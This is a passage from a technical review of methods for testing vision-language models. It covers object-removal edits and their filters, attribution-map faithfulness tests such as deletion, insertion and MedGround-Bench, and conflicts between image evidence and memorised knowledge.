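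The training raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, to 58.95%, on VQA-CP v2, a benchmark whose training and test questions have different distributions of answers. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain partly to better use of the right objects, but their detailed results allow another explanation. With one of the base models, removing objects raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 42.0% to 75.0% but slightly lowered it on open questions, from 46.3% to 45.5%. Better use of the image should help with both kinds of question, whereas weakening a tendency to answer "yes" or "no" would help mainly with yes-or-no questions.

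### How many edits succeed

Carragher and colleagues generated 201,822 edits and kept about 35,000 examples. They checked the edits by giving Qwen2-VL-7B the original and edited images and asking, for removals, whether the object was present in both. Two people then rated samples of the remaining examples. The table combines training and validation examples. Examples in the second row each pair one edited image with one original, so they use the same edits as the first row.

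| Questions | Edit | Generated | Kept | New labels rated correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA, colour and shape | Change the object | 141,003 | 13,996 (9.9%) | 76% |
| WebQA, two images | Change the object in one image | same edits | 9,088 (6.4%) | 82% |
| WebQA, yes or no | Remove the object | 11,077 | 2,072 (18.7%) | 87% |
| VQAv2 | Remove the object | 49,742 | 9,595 (19.3%) | 92% |
| OK-VQA | Remove the object | 4,648 | 474 (10.2%) | 93% |

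The published total leaves out the 4,648 OK-VQA edits. Including them brings it to 206,470. Carragher and colleagues accept the risk that their check rejects good edits, because they can generate more.

Replacement gives clearer results in principle, but it fails more often than removal. With 76% of labels correct, a VLM that read every edited image perfectly would still count as wrong on about a quarter of the colour and shape questions. The ratings are also uncertain, since the two raters disagreed on 30 of 300 images and their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.45. Because most labels were correct, two people who rated at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 82% of the time.

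Another problem with the automatic check is that it used Qwen2-VL-7B, which was also one of the models Carragher and colleagues tested. An edit stayed in the dataset only if this model detected the change when asked about it directly, so the remaining edits may be easier for Qwen2-VL than for other models.

Other studies kept more of their edits. Wang and colleagues inspected theirs by hand and discarded about 10% that had failed or had changed something outside the target. In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, editing succeeded for 4,396 of 5,079 images (86.6%), and each success cost about 0.15 yuan. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports that 35.5% of object removals passed its filters on one dataset and 41.1% on another. These rates can't be used to rank the editors, because a stricter filter lowers the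 yield but leaves fewer faulty images in the dataset.

### Leftovers and traces of editing

An edit can remove an object but leave signs of it. Carragher and colleagues mention shadows and reflections, and *BEAF* (2024) gives the example of a cat's tail that remains after the cat is removed. If the bat's shadow is still on the grass and the model answers "a bat", it may have interpreted the image correctly.

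BEAF contains 26,118 image-question pairs, some with the original image and some with an object removed. The masks often missed part of the object, so BEAF widened them before inpainting. It used LaMa rather than diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, because LaMa was better at removing objects. Widening adds proportionally more area to the masks of thin objects. For a bat 400 pixels long and 30 thick, a 10-pixel margin raises the masked area from 12,000 to 21,000 pixels and covers part of the batter's hands.

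*Behind the Magic, MERLIM* (2023) checks its edited images with two other networks. The detector YOLOv7 should no longer find the removed object, and ResNet50's features for the whole image should stay almost the same. Both checks are useful, but a detector won't detect a leftover shadow, and a blurred patch where the object was may barely change the whole-image features.

Such a patch could mislead an experiment in the opposite direction. Carragher and colleagues trained VLMs on edited images to identify questions that the edits had made unanswerable. A model could learn to do this by detecting LaMa's traces rather than the object's absence. To test for this, they paired questions with unrelated, unedited photographs. These contain no traces, so a model that had learned only to detect editing should fail to classify the questions as unanswerable. The table shows how often each model classified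 them correctly before and after training.

| Model | WebQA | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 11% → 80% | 28% → 62% | 7% → 28% |
| Phi-3 | 30% → 36% | 34% → 60% | 37% → 27% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0% → 24% | 7% → 59% | 6% → 28% |

Carragher and colleagues conclude that the trained models aren't simply detecting images that LaMa has modified. The evidence is strong for Qwen2-VL on WebQA but weaker elsewhere, and Phi-3 got worse on OK-VQA. The test also can't show that a model ignores the traces LaMa leaves when they are present. To check this, a researcher could inpaint a patch of grass, leave the bat alone and see whether the model still answers "a bat".

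*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* includes a similar control. The same editor received the original photographs with an instruction to preserve their content, so any change in the answers must come from the editing process. The table compares this control with real removals on the same 500 photographs, using Qwen3.5-9B. The shift is half the sum of the absolute changes in the answers' probabilities, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

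| Order of output | Edit | Mean shift | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then explanation | Preserve content | 0.035 | 3.6% |
| Answer first, then explanation | Remove an object | 0.096 | 9.4% |
| Reasoning first, then answer | Preserve content | 0.079 | 8.0% |
| Reasoning first, then answer | Remove an object | 0.138 | 13.8% |

Removing an object changed clearly more answers than the control, which processed the image without removing anything. But the control still changed more than a third as many answers as removal did, and more than half as many when the model reasoned first. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the missing object mattered. The low rate of change after removal can be explained by how the objects were chosen. Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked small, removable objects from each image without seeing the question, so many of them had nothing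 to do with the answer.

### Changes outside the target

Editors that follow written instructions may redraw parts of the photograph they weren't asked to change. One example that Ding and colleagues gave their language model in 2025 replaces a firefighter's hose with a cello and also turns the man into a woman, although the accompanying rules allow only one change. The example doesn't mention the firefighter's protective clothing, and that clothing may be enough for a model to answer "firefighter".

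Their 2026 version checks each edit automatically:

1. A language model reads the editing instruction and identifies the target.
2. The detector Moondream 3 finds the target, SAM 2 masks it, and the software slightly widens the mask. For an added object, it uses the edited image, and otherwise the original.
3. The software aligns the two images, because editors sometimes shift or stretch the whole picture.
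4. It marks each pixel whose colour, edges or local structure have clearly changed.
5. The edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the mask and less than 30% of those outside it have changed.

The editor retries each failed edit once, and about a fifth of these retries succeed. The check agreed with one human annotator in 89.8% of cases and with the other in 95.3%, while the two annotators agreed with each other in 86.7%.

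These thresholds are loose for small objects. The bat covers 12,000 pixels of an 896 × 896 image. Ignoring the margin, an edit could pass while changing just over 1,200 of the bat's pixels and about 237,000 pixels elsewhere, nearly 20 times the bat's area.

The filters in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* are stricter about the background. At most 20% of the image may change, and at least half of the changed pixels must lie inside a mask of the object made with Grounding DINO and SAM. For the bat, the second rule limits the total change to 24,000 pixels, or 3% of the image. Neither rule ensures that the whole bat was removed, because an edit that erased only the handle would meet both. Three annotators therefore checked the images. Across 180 judgements, they found that the right object had disappeared in 93.3% and that the question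 still made sense in 86.1%.

### Keeping only the answers that changed

Some studies discard every edit that leaves the model's answer unchanged. Wang and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly on the original image but no longer gave that answer to after the edit. They describe this change as a failure, but if the edit turns a red car green, the model should no longer answer "yes" to "Is the car red?"

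The filter suits their purpose, because tracing how evidence moves through the model requires cases in which the evidence had an effect. It also means that the edited property was necessary in every case they studied. The sample therefore can't show how often VLMs rely on the colour of a car, because the filter removed the cases in which the models didn't rely on it.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* also uses object removal as a filter. It inpaints one object per photograph and excludes photographs where the model still detects the object from context. The remaining photographs are suitable for studying how a model locates an object it sees, but they underrepresent objects that are easy to guess from their surroundings, such as a bat in a stadium.

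Filtering for changed answers also increases the share of cases affected by faulty editing. In the control with Qwen3.5-9B, editing without removing anything changed 3.6% of answers, and removing an object changed 9.4%. If editing has a similar side effect when an object is removed, up to 38% of the changed answers could be due to the editing itself rather than the missing object. The filter would keep all of these cases and discard most of the unaffected ones.

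Xiong and colleagues guard against this in MedGround-Bench, the set of chest X-ray questions on which they tested MedFocus. Each question asks about a finding that is present, and experts have drawn boxes around it. A question stays in the set for a given model only if it passes three checks:

1. The model answers correctly on the original X-ray.
2. The answer changes when RadEdit, an inpainting model for X-rays, removes the finding from the experts' boxes.
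3. The answer stays the same after each of two edits to everything outside the boxes.

The third check excludes models that change their answer after any edit. Between 1.4% and 20.3% of questions passed all three, depending on the model, the dataset and whether the model reasoned before answering. On ImaGenome, Gemma3-4B answered 84.7% of questions correctly without written reasoning, but only 3.0% of all questions passed the other two checks. It may still have used the X-ray for the rest, if evidence outside the boxes was enough or RadEdit left part of the finding visible. It may also have tended to answer "yes".

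The checks favour questions with the simplest kind of dependence. If the evidence inside the boxes and the evidence outside them would each be enough alone, the second check removes the question, and if the model needs both, the third check is likely to remove it. Xiong and colleagues point out that the boxes contain evidence that is necessary under these edits, but not necessarily all the evidence a model uses.

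On ImaGenome, the filter also raised the share of questions about findings that span more than two anatomical regions, from 27.8% to 44.7%. Xiong and colleagues present this as evidence that the benchmark doesn't neglect widespread findings. The increase probably also reflects the size of the edits, since inpainting a larger area is more likely to change an answer.

### Blanking, blurring and inpainting

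A model may treat whatever replaces a removed part of an image as evidence. Kong, Gong and Wang (2024), in *LCE*, studied a classifier that sorts breast ultrasound scans into normal, benign and malignant. It classified an all-black image as benign with a probability of 96%. Benign tumours look like dark areas in these scans, so a blacked-out region can resemble one. If the classifier changes from "malignant" to "benign" after a researcher blacks out a tumour, the black patch may have caused part of the change.

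Kong and colleagues replaced the black pixels with random ones that have the same mean and variance as the dataset. This avoids the resemblance to a tumour, but random pixels aren't neutral for every model. The VLMs in Lotfinia and colleagues' test defaulted to "no" when shown pure noise. Wang and colleagues also warn that strong noise can produce images unlike anything in a model's training data, which makes the results hard to interpret. Before choosing a fill, a researcher can ask the model the same question about an image made only of that fill. A highly confident answer suggests that the fill will bias results toward that answer.

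| Method | What may remain | What it may add |
|---|---|---|
| Black or grey fill | The object's silhouette, if the fill follows its outline | A dark shape with sharp edges |
| Random pixels | The silhouette | Texture that no photograph contains |
| Blur | Colour, direction and rough shape | An out-of-focus patch |
| Inpainting | Shadows, reflections and missed edges | Invented content or traces of the editor |

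MedFocus selects the anatomical region whose removal lowers the answer's probability most. Xiong and colleagues compared ways of hiding regions in MedFocus by measuring how well the selected region matched the experts' boxes. Inpainting did not give the best match, although it produces the most natural images.

| What MedFocus hides | Fill | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The region's exact mask | Inpainting | 32.7% | 45.2% | 65.0% |
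| The region's exact mask | Black | 33.8% | 43.6% | 69.7% |
| The box around the region | Inpainting | 32.3% | 44.5% | 64.8% |
| The box around the region | Black | 37.9% | 45.4% | 77.7% |

Blacking out boxes gave an IoU of 37.9%, compared with 32.3% for inpainting them. Xiong and colleagues had selected the questions with inpainting, which should have favoured inpainting if anything, so the reference boxes can't explain this advantage. Almost all of the improvement was in recall, meaning that the reported regions covered more of the experts' boxes but were hardly more precise. With exact masks, blacking out and inpainting differed by only about one percentage point.

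A black box over the left lung in an X-ray hides the disease, the lung and everything else in the box, so it tests whether the model's answer depends on that part of the image. Inpainting with healthy tissue should remove only the disease, so any change in the answer can be linked to the disease more directly. The black box removes more, which helps in finding a region, but it can't distinguish a model that relied on signs of the disease from one that relied only on the lung being visible.

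For a subset of the questions, Xiong and colleagues also replaced the disease with a different one, for instance by adding a collapsed lung when the question was about another finding. The IoU was 32.2%, compared with 41.1% for healthy tissue and 45.6% for black boxes, possibly because the new disease can resemble the original closely enough for the model to keep answering "yes". The probability would then drop only slightly, even if the model had relied on the region.

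## Whether attribution maps are faithful

A researcher who sees a bright patch over the bat and concludes that the model used the bat is relying on an argument with several steps:

1. The map depends on this model and this answer, and would look different for another model or another answer.
2. The bright places contributed more to the target score than the dim ones.
3. Altering the bright places therefore lowers the target score more than altering other places would.
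4. The score falls because the evidence is gone, not because of whatever replaced it.

A map can fail at any of these steps and still cover the bat. None of them depends on whether the map covers the object a person would point to, which is what makes a map plausible. Many published comparisons nevertheless measure only plausibility.

### What overlap with an object measures

Li and colleagues, who introduced TAM, state that their metrics measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. They score nouns and function words separately. For a noun, an automatic brightness threshold turns the map into a region, and Obj-IoU is the IoU of that region with the object's mask. Function words such as "the" and "and" should need no evidence from the image. For these, Func-IoU is the share of the image where the map stays below the average threshold for the nouns. The overall score is the harmonic mean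 of the two:

F1-IoU = 2 × Obj-IoU × Func-IoU / (Obj-IoU + Func-IoU)

The table gives scores for captions that Qwen2-VL-2B wrote for COCO photographs. The harmonic mean keeps nearly blank maps from scoring highest. Attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers, leaves most of the image dark for every word.

| Method | Obj-IoU | Func-IoU | F1-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 5.7% | 96.5% | 10.8% |
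| Grad-CAM++ | 19.5% | 62.8% | 29.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 21.2% | 51.9% | 30.1% |
| TAM | 27.4% | 68.4% | 39.1% |
| ERCR | 29.4% | 91.6% | 44.5% |

ERCR, which processes the photograph at three sizes, scores 5.4 points higher than TAM overall. Most of that lead comes from function words. ERCR would still reach 42.1% if it had TAM's object score and kept its own function-word score.

Func-IoU also assumes that function words don't depend on the image, which isn't always true. Li and colleagues include pronouns among the function words. If a VLM writes "She is holding a bat", the choice of "she" probably depends on the photograph, and a faithful map for that word would highlight the person. Func-IoU would count that highlight as an error. Obj-IoU also counts faithful highlights as errors when the model infers a noun from the scene.

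Liang and colleagues, who introduced ERCR, found that subtracting the maps of earlier words from the maps of nouns removed 83% of the brightness outside the object's mask, but also 58% of the brightness inside it. Overlap with the mask can't show whether the lost brightness marked something the model used.

### Scrambling the model

It is easy to check whether an attribution map depends on the model at all. The best-known test, proposed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018), replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and draws the map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains learned behaviour should change. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites this test among earlier ways of evaluating maps.

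The test is useful because it can expose a method that doesn't use the network, such as an edge detector, whose output would be the same after randomisation. An edge detector would trace the outlines of the bat, the batter and the fence, and a viewer might take the result for an explanation. A related check is to compute the map for a different answer. TAM's placebo test, which used the maps of earlier words, is a version of this check for generated text.

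Passing the weight-randomisation test is weak evidence that a map is faithful, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent how the model uses them. For example, Grad-CAM can highlight parts of an image that the network can't use. Those highlights come from the learned weights, so they would probably change if the weights were randomised. The test is also awkward to run on a VLM. A randomised VLM produces nonsense, so the researcher has to keep the original answer and compute the map for a word that the randomised model would never have produced.

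### Networks with known workings

To check whether the bright places contributed more, we would have to know what the network computes, and nobody knows that for a large trained model. One response is to train a small network on artificial images in which the designer decides what the evidence is. Zhang and colleagues show that this isn't enough. They trained a network on images where objects at the centre and at the edge both counted as evidence, and it reached 100% accuracy on its training images while using only the objects at the edge. A faithful map of that network would have highlighted only the edge objects, so it would have looked half wrong when compared with the evidence the designer chose.

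So they set the weights by hand. Their main network receives an image with patches of several colours on a dark background and names the colour that covers the most pixels. For each colour, three small units return 1 if the pixel's red, green and blue values match exactly, and 0 otherwise. The detector combines them:

detector output = max(0, red match + green match + blue match − 2)

Three matches give 1 and two give 0. Later layers count the ones for each colour, and softmax turns the counts into probabilities. Every pixel of the colour with the highest count therefore supports the answer equally, every pixel of another listed colour counts against it, and the background has no effect.

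Zhang and colleagues compared each method's maps with these known contributions. Their score combines precision and recall, and a method passes if it reaches 0.5.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Weights feature maps by average gradients | Passes for supporting evidence only |
| DeepSHAP | Approximates Shapley values | Finds the relevant pixels but often confuses support with opposition |
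| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients as the image fades in | Passes only if it starts from the true background colour |
| Occlusion | Covers one patch at a time | Passes only if it covers patches with the true background colour |
| LIME | Fits a simple model to the effects of hiding segments | Passes with SAM's segments, fails with those of an older segmenter |

Integrated gradients and occlusion passed when the starting colour matched the true background, which had a value of 20 out of 255 in each channel. They failed when it was pure black, though a person would hardly notice the difference. No one knows the equivalent of the true background for a VLM.

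A method that fails this test can't be trusted on every network of this type, but passing is much weaker evidence that a method is faithful. The test was easy for Grad-CAM because the network counts a colour's pixels in the same way wherever they are, so averaging the gradient over locations, which causes many of Grad-CAM's errors, probably loses little. Zhang and colleagues also blurred the reference maps to allow for Grad-CAM's coarse grid. Their networks contain no attention layers, so the result is only weak evidence about Grad-CAM on a VLM.

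### Deletion and insertion

For trained models, most researchers alter the image in order of the map's brightness and measure how the target score changes. Deletion starts with the photograph and removes the brightest regions first. Insertion starts with a blurred or blank copy and restores the brightest regions first. The result of each test is the area under the curve of the target score. A good map has a low deletion score, because the target score falls quickly as regions are removed, and a high insertion score, because the target score rises quickly as they are restored.

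Suppose a model gives "bat" a probability of 0.9 with the photograph and 0.1 with a blurred copy. Map A ranks the photograph's four equal parts, from most to least important, as bat, crowd, jersey and grass, and map B ranks them in reverse. The table gives invented probabilities as the parts are removed. The scores at the bottom are on a scale where the photograph counts as 1 and the blurred copy as 0.

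| Parts blurred | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Two | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Three | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| All four | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Deletion score | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Insertion score | 0.78 | 0.22 |

If the deletion and insertion tests use the same replacement image, reversing a map's pixel ranking swaps its two scores, because removing the lowest-ranked pixels first produces the same images as restoring them last. A random ranking therefore gets the same score on both tests, on average. If a map's deletion score is higher than its insertion score, reversing its ranking would improve both.

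Xing and colleagues ran both tests on samples where every model's answer clearly depended on the image. They compared their optimised masks with Grad-CAM and with iterated integrated attributions (IIA), a gradient method designed for transformers. They report no IIA results for Cambrian because some of its encoders aren't transformers.

| Model and method | MMVP, deletion | MMVP, insertion | CV-Bench, deletion | CV-Bench, insertion |
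|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Grad-CAM | 0.679 | 0.441 | 0.651 | 0.587 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, IIA | 0.401 | 0.805 | 0.457 | 0.884 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, optimised mask | 0.366 | 0.811 | 0.402 | 0.965 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Grad-CAM | 0.341 | 0.501 | 0.443 | 0.562 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, IIA | 0.576 | 0.551 | 0.660 | 0.553 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, optimised mask | 0.305 | 0.778 | 0.295 | 0.924 |
| Cambrian-8B, Grad-CAM | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.471 | 0.599 |
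| Cambrian-8B, optimised mask | 0.375 | 0.657 | 0.340 | 0.849 |

On LLaVA-1.5, Grad-CAM's deletion score was higher than its insertion score on all three benchmarks that Xing and colleagues used. If both tests used the same blurred copy, Grad-CAM ranked image regions worse than chance on this model. It ranked them better than chance on LLaVA-OneVision and Cambrian. IIA, by contrast, did well on LLaVA-1.5 and poorly on LLaVA-OneVision. A method that does well on one VLM may therefore do poorly on another.

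The optimised masks scored best in every comparison, but Xing and colleagues' method optimises almost exactly the quantities that the two tests measure. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* presents this as a strength of search methods, since they evaluate the model on altered images and gradient methods don't. That is a fair point about what the masks mean, but optimising for the tests makes the scores a poor basis for comparing these masks with other maps. A search may find a pattern of blur that lowers the score for reasons unrelated to the evidence. IIA's results on LLaVA-1.5 are more informative, since it scored nearly as well without optimising for the test.

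The choice of replacement image also affects scores a good deal. When Xing and colleagues used a blank image instead of a blurred one, their method's insertion score on MMVP fell from 0.811 to 0.644, and with random noise it fell to 0.696.

Zhang and colleagues used their hand-built network to measure how much harm a bad replacement can do. They added channels that respond to any colour outside the network's list and connected them at random to the counting layers. Painting a pixel an unlisted colour to remove it then disturbs the output, much as an unfamiliar image might disturb a trained network. They ranked attribution methods by deletion and insertion, then used rank correlation (where 1 means perfect agreement) to compare these rankings with the true one.

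| Network | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores unlisted colours | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Disturbed by unlisted colours | 0.02 | 0.47 |

When the replacement disturbed the network, the insertion test's ranking of methods was almost unrelated to their faithfulness. It is unknown how strongly blur or grey patches disturb a real VLM. Even under good conditions the correlations were moderate, so a lead of a few hundredths on either test is little reason to prefer one method over another.

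### Perturbation tests on generated text

Li and colleagues reject tests of this kind for VLMs altogether. An image classifier always has a score for "bat", but a VLM shown an altered image may write a different sentence, in which "bat" comes later or not at all. They argue that comparing the model's confidence in a word before and after the alteration is then meaningless, because the word has vanished or its context has changed. They also object to the amount of computation, since every word needs its own set of altered images.

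The objection applies only if the model writes a new answer for each altered image. Liang and colleagues avoid it by keeping the original answer fixed, as Xing and colleagues do, and rescoring the target word for each altered image. The number of altered images still grows with the number of words to explain, so the complaint about the amount of computation is still partly valid.

When the text is fixed, the words before "bat" stay in place after the bat is removed from the photograph, so the fall in probability will understate how much the model depended on the image to produce the sentence. The model also has to continue a text that it might not have generated for the altered image. The test therefore measures what supports this word in this sentence. To find out what the model would have said about the altered image, a researcher has to have the model generate a new answer.

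Liang and colleagues applied the fixed-answer test to words that match an object's mask in COCO photographs. The table shows how far the word's log-probability falls after removing the 10% of the image where the map is brightest, and how far it rises after restoring only that 10%. The raw map is TAM's starting map, before any subtraction or filtering.

| Model | Fall: raw map | Fall: TAM | Fall: ERCR | Rise: raw map | Rise: TAM | Rise: ERCR |
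|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.87 | 0.94 | 1.21 | 1.79 | 2.00 | 2.21 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 0.16 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.53 | 2.58 | 2.97 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.12 | 1.07 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.19 | 0.97 | 1.26 | 2.37 | 3.83 | 4.44 |

On InternVL2.5-8B, removing the brightest tenth of ERCR's map lowered the word's log-probability by 1.24, which cut its probability by about 71%. Removing the brightest tenth of the raw map lowered the log-probability by only 0.12, a cut of about 11% in probability. TAM beat the raw map on all four models, and ERCR beat TAM.

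This is better evidence for both methods than their overlap with masks. It also partly addresses the worry that subtraction deletes real evidence, since the cleaned maps should have done worse if that were the main effect. The cause of the improvement is less clear. Raw maps contain isolated bright tokens that use up part of the 10%, so the noise filter alone might account for much of the gain, and Liang and colleagues didn't run the deletion test on a map with only the filter. The choice of words also favours maps that cover objects, because a noun with a matching mask names something in the photograph, and that object is usually the best evidence. The test didn't include relation words such as "holding" or objects that the model inferred from the scene.

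Yuan and colleagues also fix the answer, but they remove visual tokens instead of pixels and track the average probability of the whole response, including the written reasoning. On the MMStar benchmark with Qwen3-VL-8B, their method, VTRACE, scored 0.600 for insertion and 0.352 for deletion. The next best, a relevance method called AttnLRP, scored 0.563 and 0.384. The weakest of the eight methods scored 0.497 and 0.463, hardly better than a random ranking. Removing a visual token is cleaner than blurring a patch, but any information about the bat in other tokens survives. A good score shows that VTRACE finds the tokens the language model relies on, but not which part of the photograph their information came from.

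Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem of changing text, because a researcher can check whether the answer changes. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* reports such a test on RePOPE cases where a VLM wrongly said that an object was present. Applying a single mask found by TRACE corrected the answer in 94.4% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 96.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. These masks clearly affect the answer, but TRACE had already tried many masks and kept the best, and any change to a wrong yes-or-no answer corrects it. Comparing them with random masks of the same size would show how much of the success depends on the mask's location.

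### MedGround-Bench

In deletion and insertion tests, each map determines which region is altered. MedGround-Bench, from Xiong and colleagues, instead tests whether a map finds a region that the answer is known to depend on. It keeps a chest X-ray question only if the model answers it correctly, editing the experts' boxes changes the answer, and editing the rest of the image doesn't. These three filters left 3,940 samples, each pairing a model with a question. The model answers directly in 1,880 of them and reasons first in 2,060. The six models are two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, and two versions of MedGemma, a medical VLM. The MedGemma models supply 55% of the direct samples, so the averages reflect them more than the others.

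Xiong and colleagues tested their own method, MedFocus, and 11 existing ones. To compare a map with the experts' boxes, they kept the highest 10% of its non-zero values, drew a box around each connected area and discarded the smallest areas. The table gives the average IoU for direct answers on the three sources of X-rays.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
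| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 5.7% | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| Asking the VLM for a box | 8.2% | 2.5% | 7.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7% | 9.4% | 13.1% |
| Single attention head | 15.9% | 6.9% | 14.3% |
| RISE (random masks) | 19.2% | 10.1% | 16.8% |
| Occlusion | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.5% | 7.4% | 18.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5% | 8.5% | 20.3% |
| Asking the VLM for a description, then MedSAM | 37.6% | 8.3% | 21.8% |
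| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that none of the 11 methods reliably finds the evidence. Grad-CAM's maps were mostly too broad. On ImaGenome they covered 81% of the experts' boxes, but more than half of what they marked lay outside the boxes, and this rose to 88% on VinDr-CXR, where the findings are smaller. Written reasoning made the task harder for some methods. On ImaGenome, Grad-CAM++ dropped from 30.5% to 23.7%, while MedFocus dropped only from 54.3% to 53.0%.

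Keeping the brightest 10% is arbitrary and may suit some maps better than others, so Xiong and colleagues chose the best threshold for three of the methods, separately for each model, using 144 questions about other patients. The figures combine all three sources.

| Method | IoU, fixed threshold | IoU, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Single attention head | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 13.2% | 26.4% |
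| Occlusion | 20.4% | 25.8% |
| MedFocus | 37.9% | no map threshold |

The objection was largely right about the low scores. Tuning the threshold doubled the integrated gradients score and nearly eliminated the differences between the three methods, but none came close to MedFocus. Grad-CAM wasn't part of this comparison, so the fixed threshold may have lowered its score too.

### Weak points of the benchmark

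The tuned scores look less impressive because gradient-weighted attention matched them, with an average IoU of about 26% over all the samples, while marking a very large part of the X-ray almost every time. Its boxes contained between 99.9% and 100% of the experts' boxes on every source, but most of the area it marked lay outside them. Tuning also worked mainly by enlarging the marked regions. For the attention head, it raised the share of the experts' boxes that the map covered from 23% to 70% and lowered precision from 35% to 31%.

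A method can place second on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR by marking most of the chest, so an IoU of 26% does not show that it has located anything. It would be useful to add a fixed box over the lungs, drawn without looking at the model, to the table. A fixed central spot was a revealing comparison of the same kind for human attention maps.

A necessary box may also be larger than the evidence the model needs, because the filters only show that the answer changes when the whole box changes. Suppose a box measures 100 × 100 pixels and the model relies on a 30 × 100 strip inside it. A perfect map would mark only the strip and get an IoU of 30%, less than a sloppy map that fills the box and spills over its edges. The experts chose the box sizes, and the filters don't correct boxes that are too large.

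Precision avoids this fault because it doesn't penalise a map for marking only part of the box. By this measure the ranking changes, with occlusion ahead of MedFocus on VinDr-CXR (22.1% against 16.0%) and PadChest-GR (44.0% against 41.1%) but behind on ImaGenome (60.3% against 64.7%). Precision can overrate maps that mark too little, since a single patch inside the box would score 100%, but these figures still make it hard to say that occlusion failed and MedFocus succeeded.

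The format also favours MedFocus, because it reports boxes around anatomical regions and the reference is a set of boxes. Its list of 11 regions and the normal X-rays it uses to find them come from ImaGenome, one of the three test sources. Its lead over the best other method is 15 points on ImaGenome, 10 on PadChest-GR and 1 on VinDr-CXR. Small findings on VinDr-CXR could explain part of that pattern, since a box around a whole lung matches a nodule poorly. The 10-point lead on PadChest-GR suggests that the advantage isn't only due to regions shared with ImaGenome.

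MedFocus also measures nearly the same thing as the filters, which is whether the answer loses support when a region changes. Occlusion and RISE do this too but scored much lower, probably partly because of the size of the regions they hide. Occlusion covers one small patch at a time, which has little effect if the neighbouring patches show the same disease, and RISE used only 64 random masks per image. MedFocus, by contrast, blacks out an entire lung. Its success may be due more to its use of large, anatomically sensible regions than to intervention itself.

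The scores also vary between models. Xiong and colleagues later added Lingshu-7B, a medical VLM based on Qwen2.5-VL, which yielded 303 samples. On ImaGenome, Grad-CAM's IoU was 8.9% for this model, compared with an average of 34.5% for the original six. On VinDr-CXR, it was 13.3%, compared with 8.5%. Their procedure picks Grad-CAM's layer separately for each model, which makes a badly chosen layer a less likely explanation for these differences. Grad-CAM's average score on a benchmark is a poor predictor of how well it will do on a new VLM.

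### From X-rays to ordinary photographs

The chest X-ray results are enough to refute the general claim that a VLM's attribution map shows what the model used. In these samples the answer demonstrably depended on the marked region, but the usual maps often missed that region or highlighted a much larger area containing it. Nothing in Grad-CAM's design makes it more reliable on photographs, and Xing and colleagues' tests of it on LLaVA-1.5 with ordinary images also suggest that it is unreliable there.

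The percentages for X-rays don't carry over to photographs. Many findings in an X-ray are faint and have no clear outline, so even experts draw loose boxes around them. A bat has sharp edges, so the map of a model that uses the bat could match the bat's mask much more closely. A general-purpose VLM has also had far more opportunity to learn features for familiar objects than for a collapsed lung, which may improve its maps on photographs. However, a bat is harder for a coarse map to locate because it fills only 1.5% of a photograph, while a lung fills a large part of an X-ray.

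The questions also differ. In MedGround-Bench the right answer is always "yes", and the test only requires that removing the finding changes the model's answer. A question such as "What is he holding?" allows a stricter test, which is to replace the bat with a baguette and check that the answer changes to "a baguette".

Xiong and colleagues chose chest X-rays because no other type of medical image has both public expert boxes and a public editing model that can alter one region. Many segmentation masks and inpainting models are available for photographs, so someone could apply the same three filters to them. Using masks instead of boxes would exclude most of the background around the object. Masks would not help with shortcuts, because the filters would still discard any photograph where the model can answer "a bat" from the stadium alone. A map that correctly highlighted the stadium would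 then have no reference region to match.

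## Knowledge conflicts between image and memory

A knowledge conflict occurs when two of a VLM's sources, such as the image and its memorised knowledge, support different answers. If someone edits a photo to make a strawberry blue, the image supports "blue" and memory supports "red", so the model's answer shows which source it used.

| Conflict | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Image against memory | A blue strawberry, with a question about its colour | "Blue" |
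| Image against image | Two photographs of the same room with different ceiling colours | The colour is uncertain |
| Missing evidence | A batter without his bat, with the question "What is he holding?" | "Nothing", or that the image doesn't show it |

Carragher and colleagues tested all three kinds in KOALA and call them parametric, source and counterfactual conflicts. Most other papers use "counterfactual" for any image that contradicts common knowledge, including the blue strawberry, so accuracy on "counterfactual images" can measure different abilities in different papers.

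### Misperception or override

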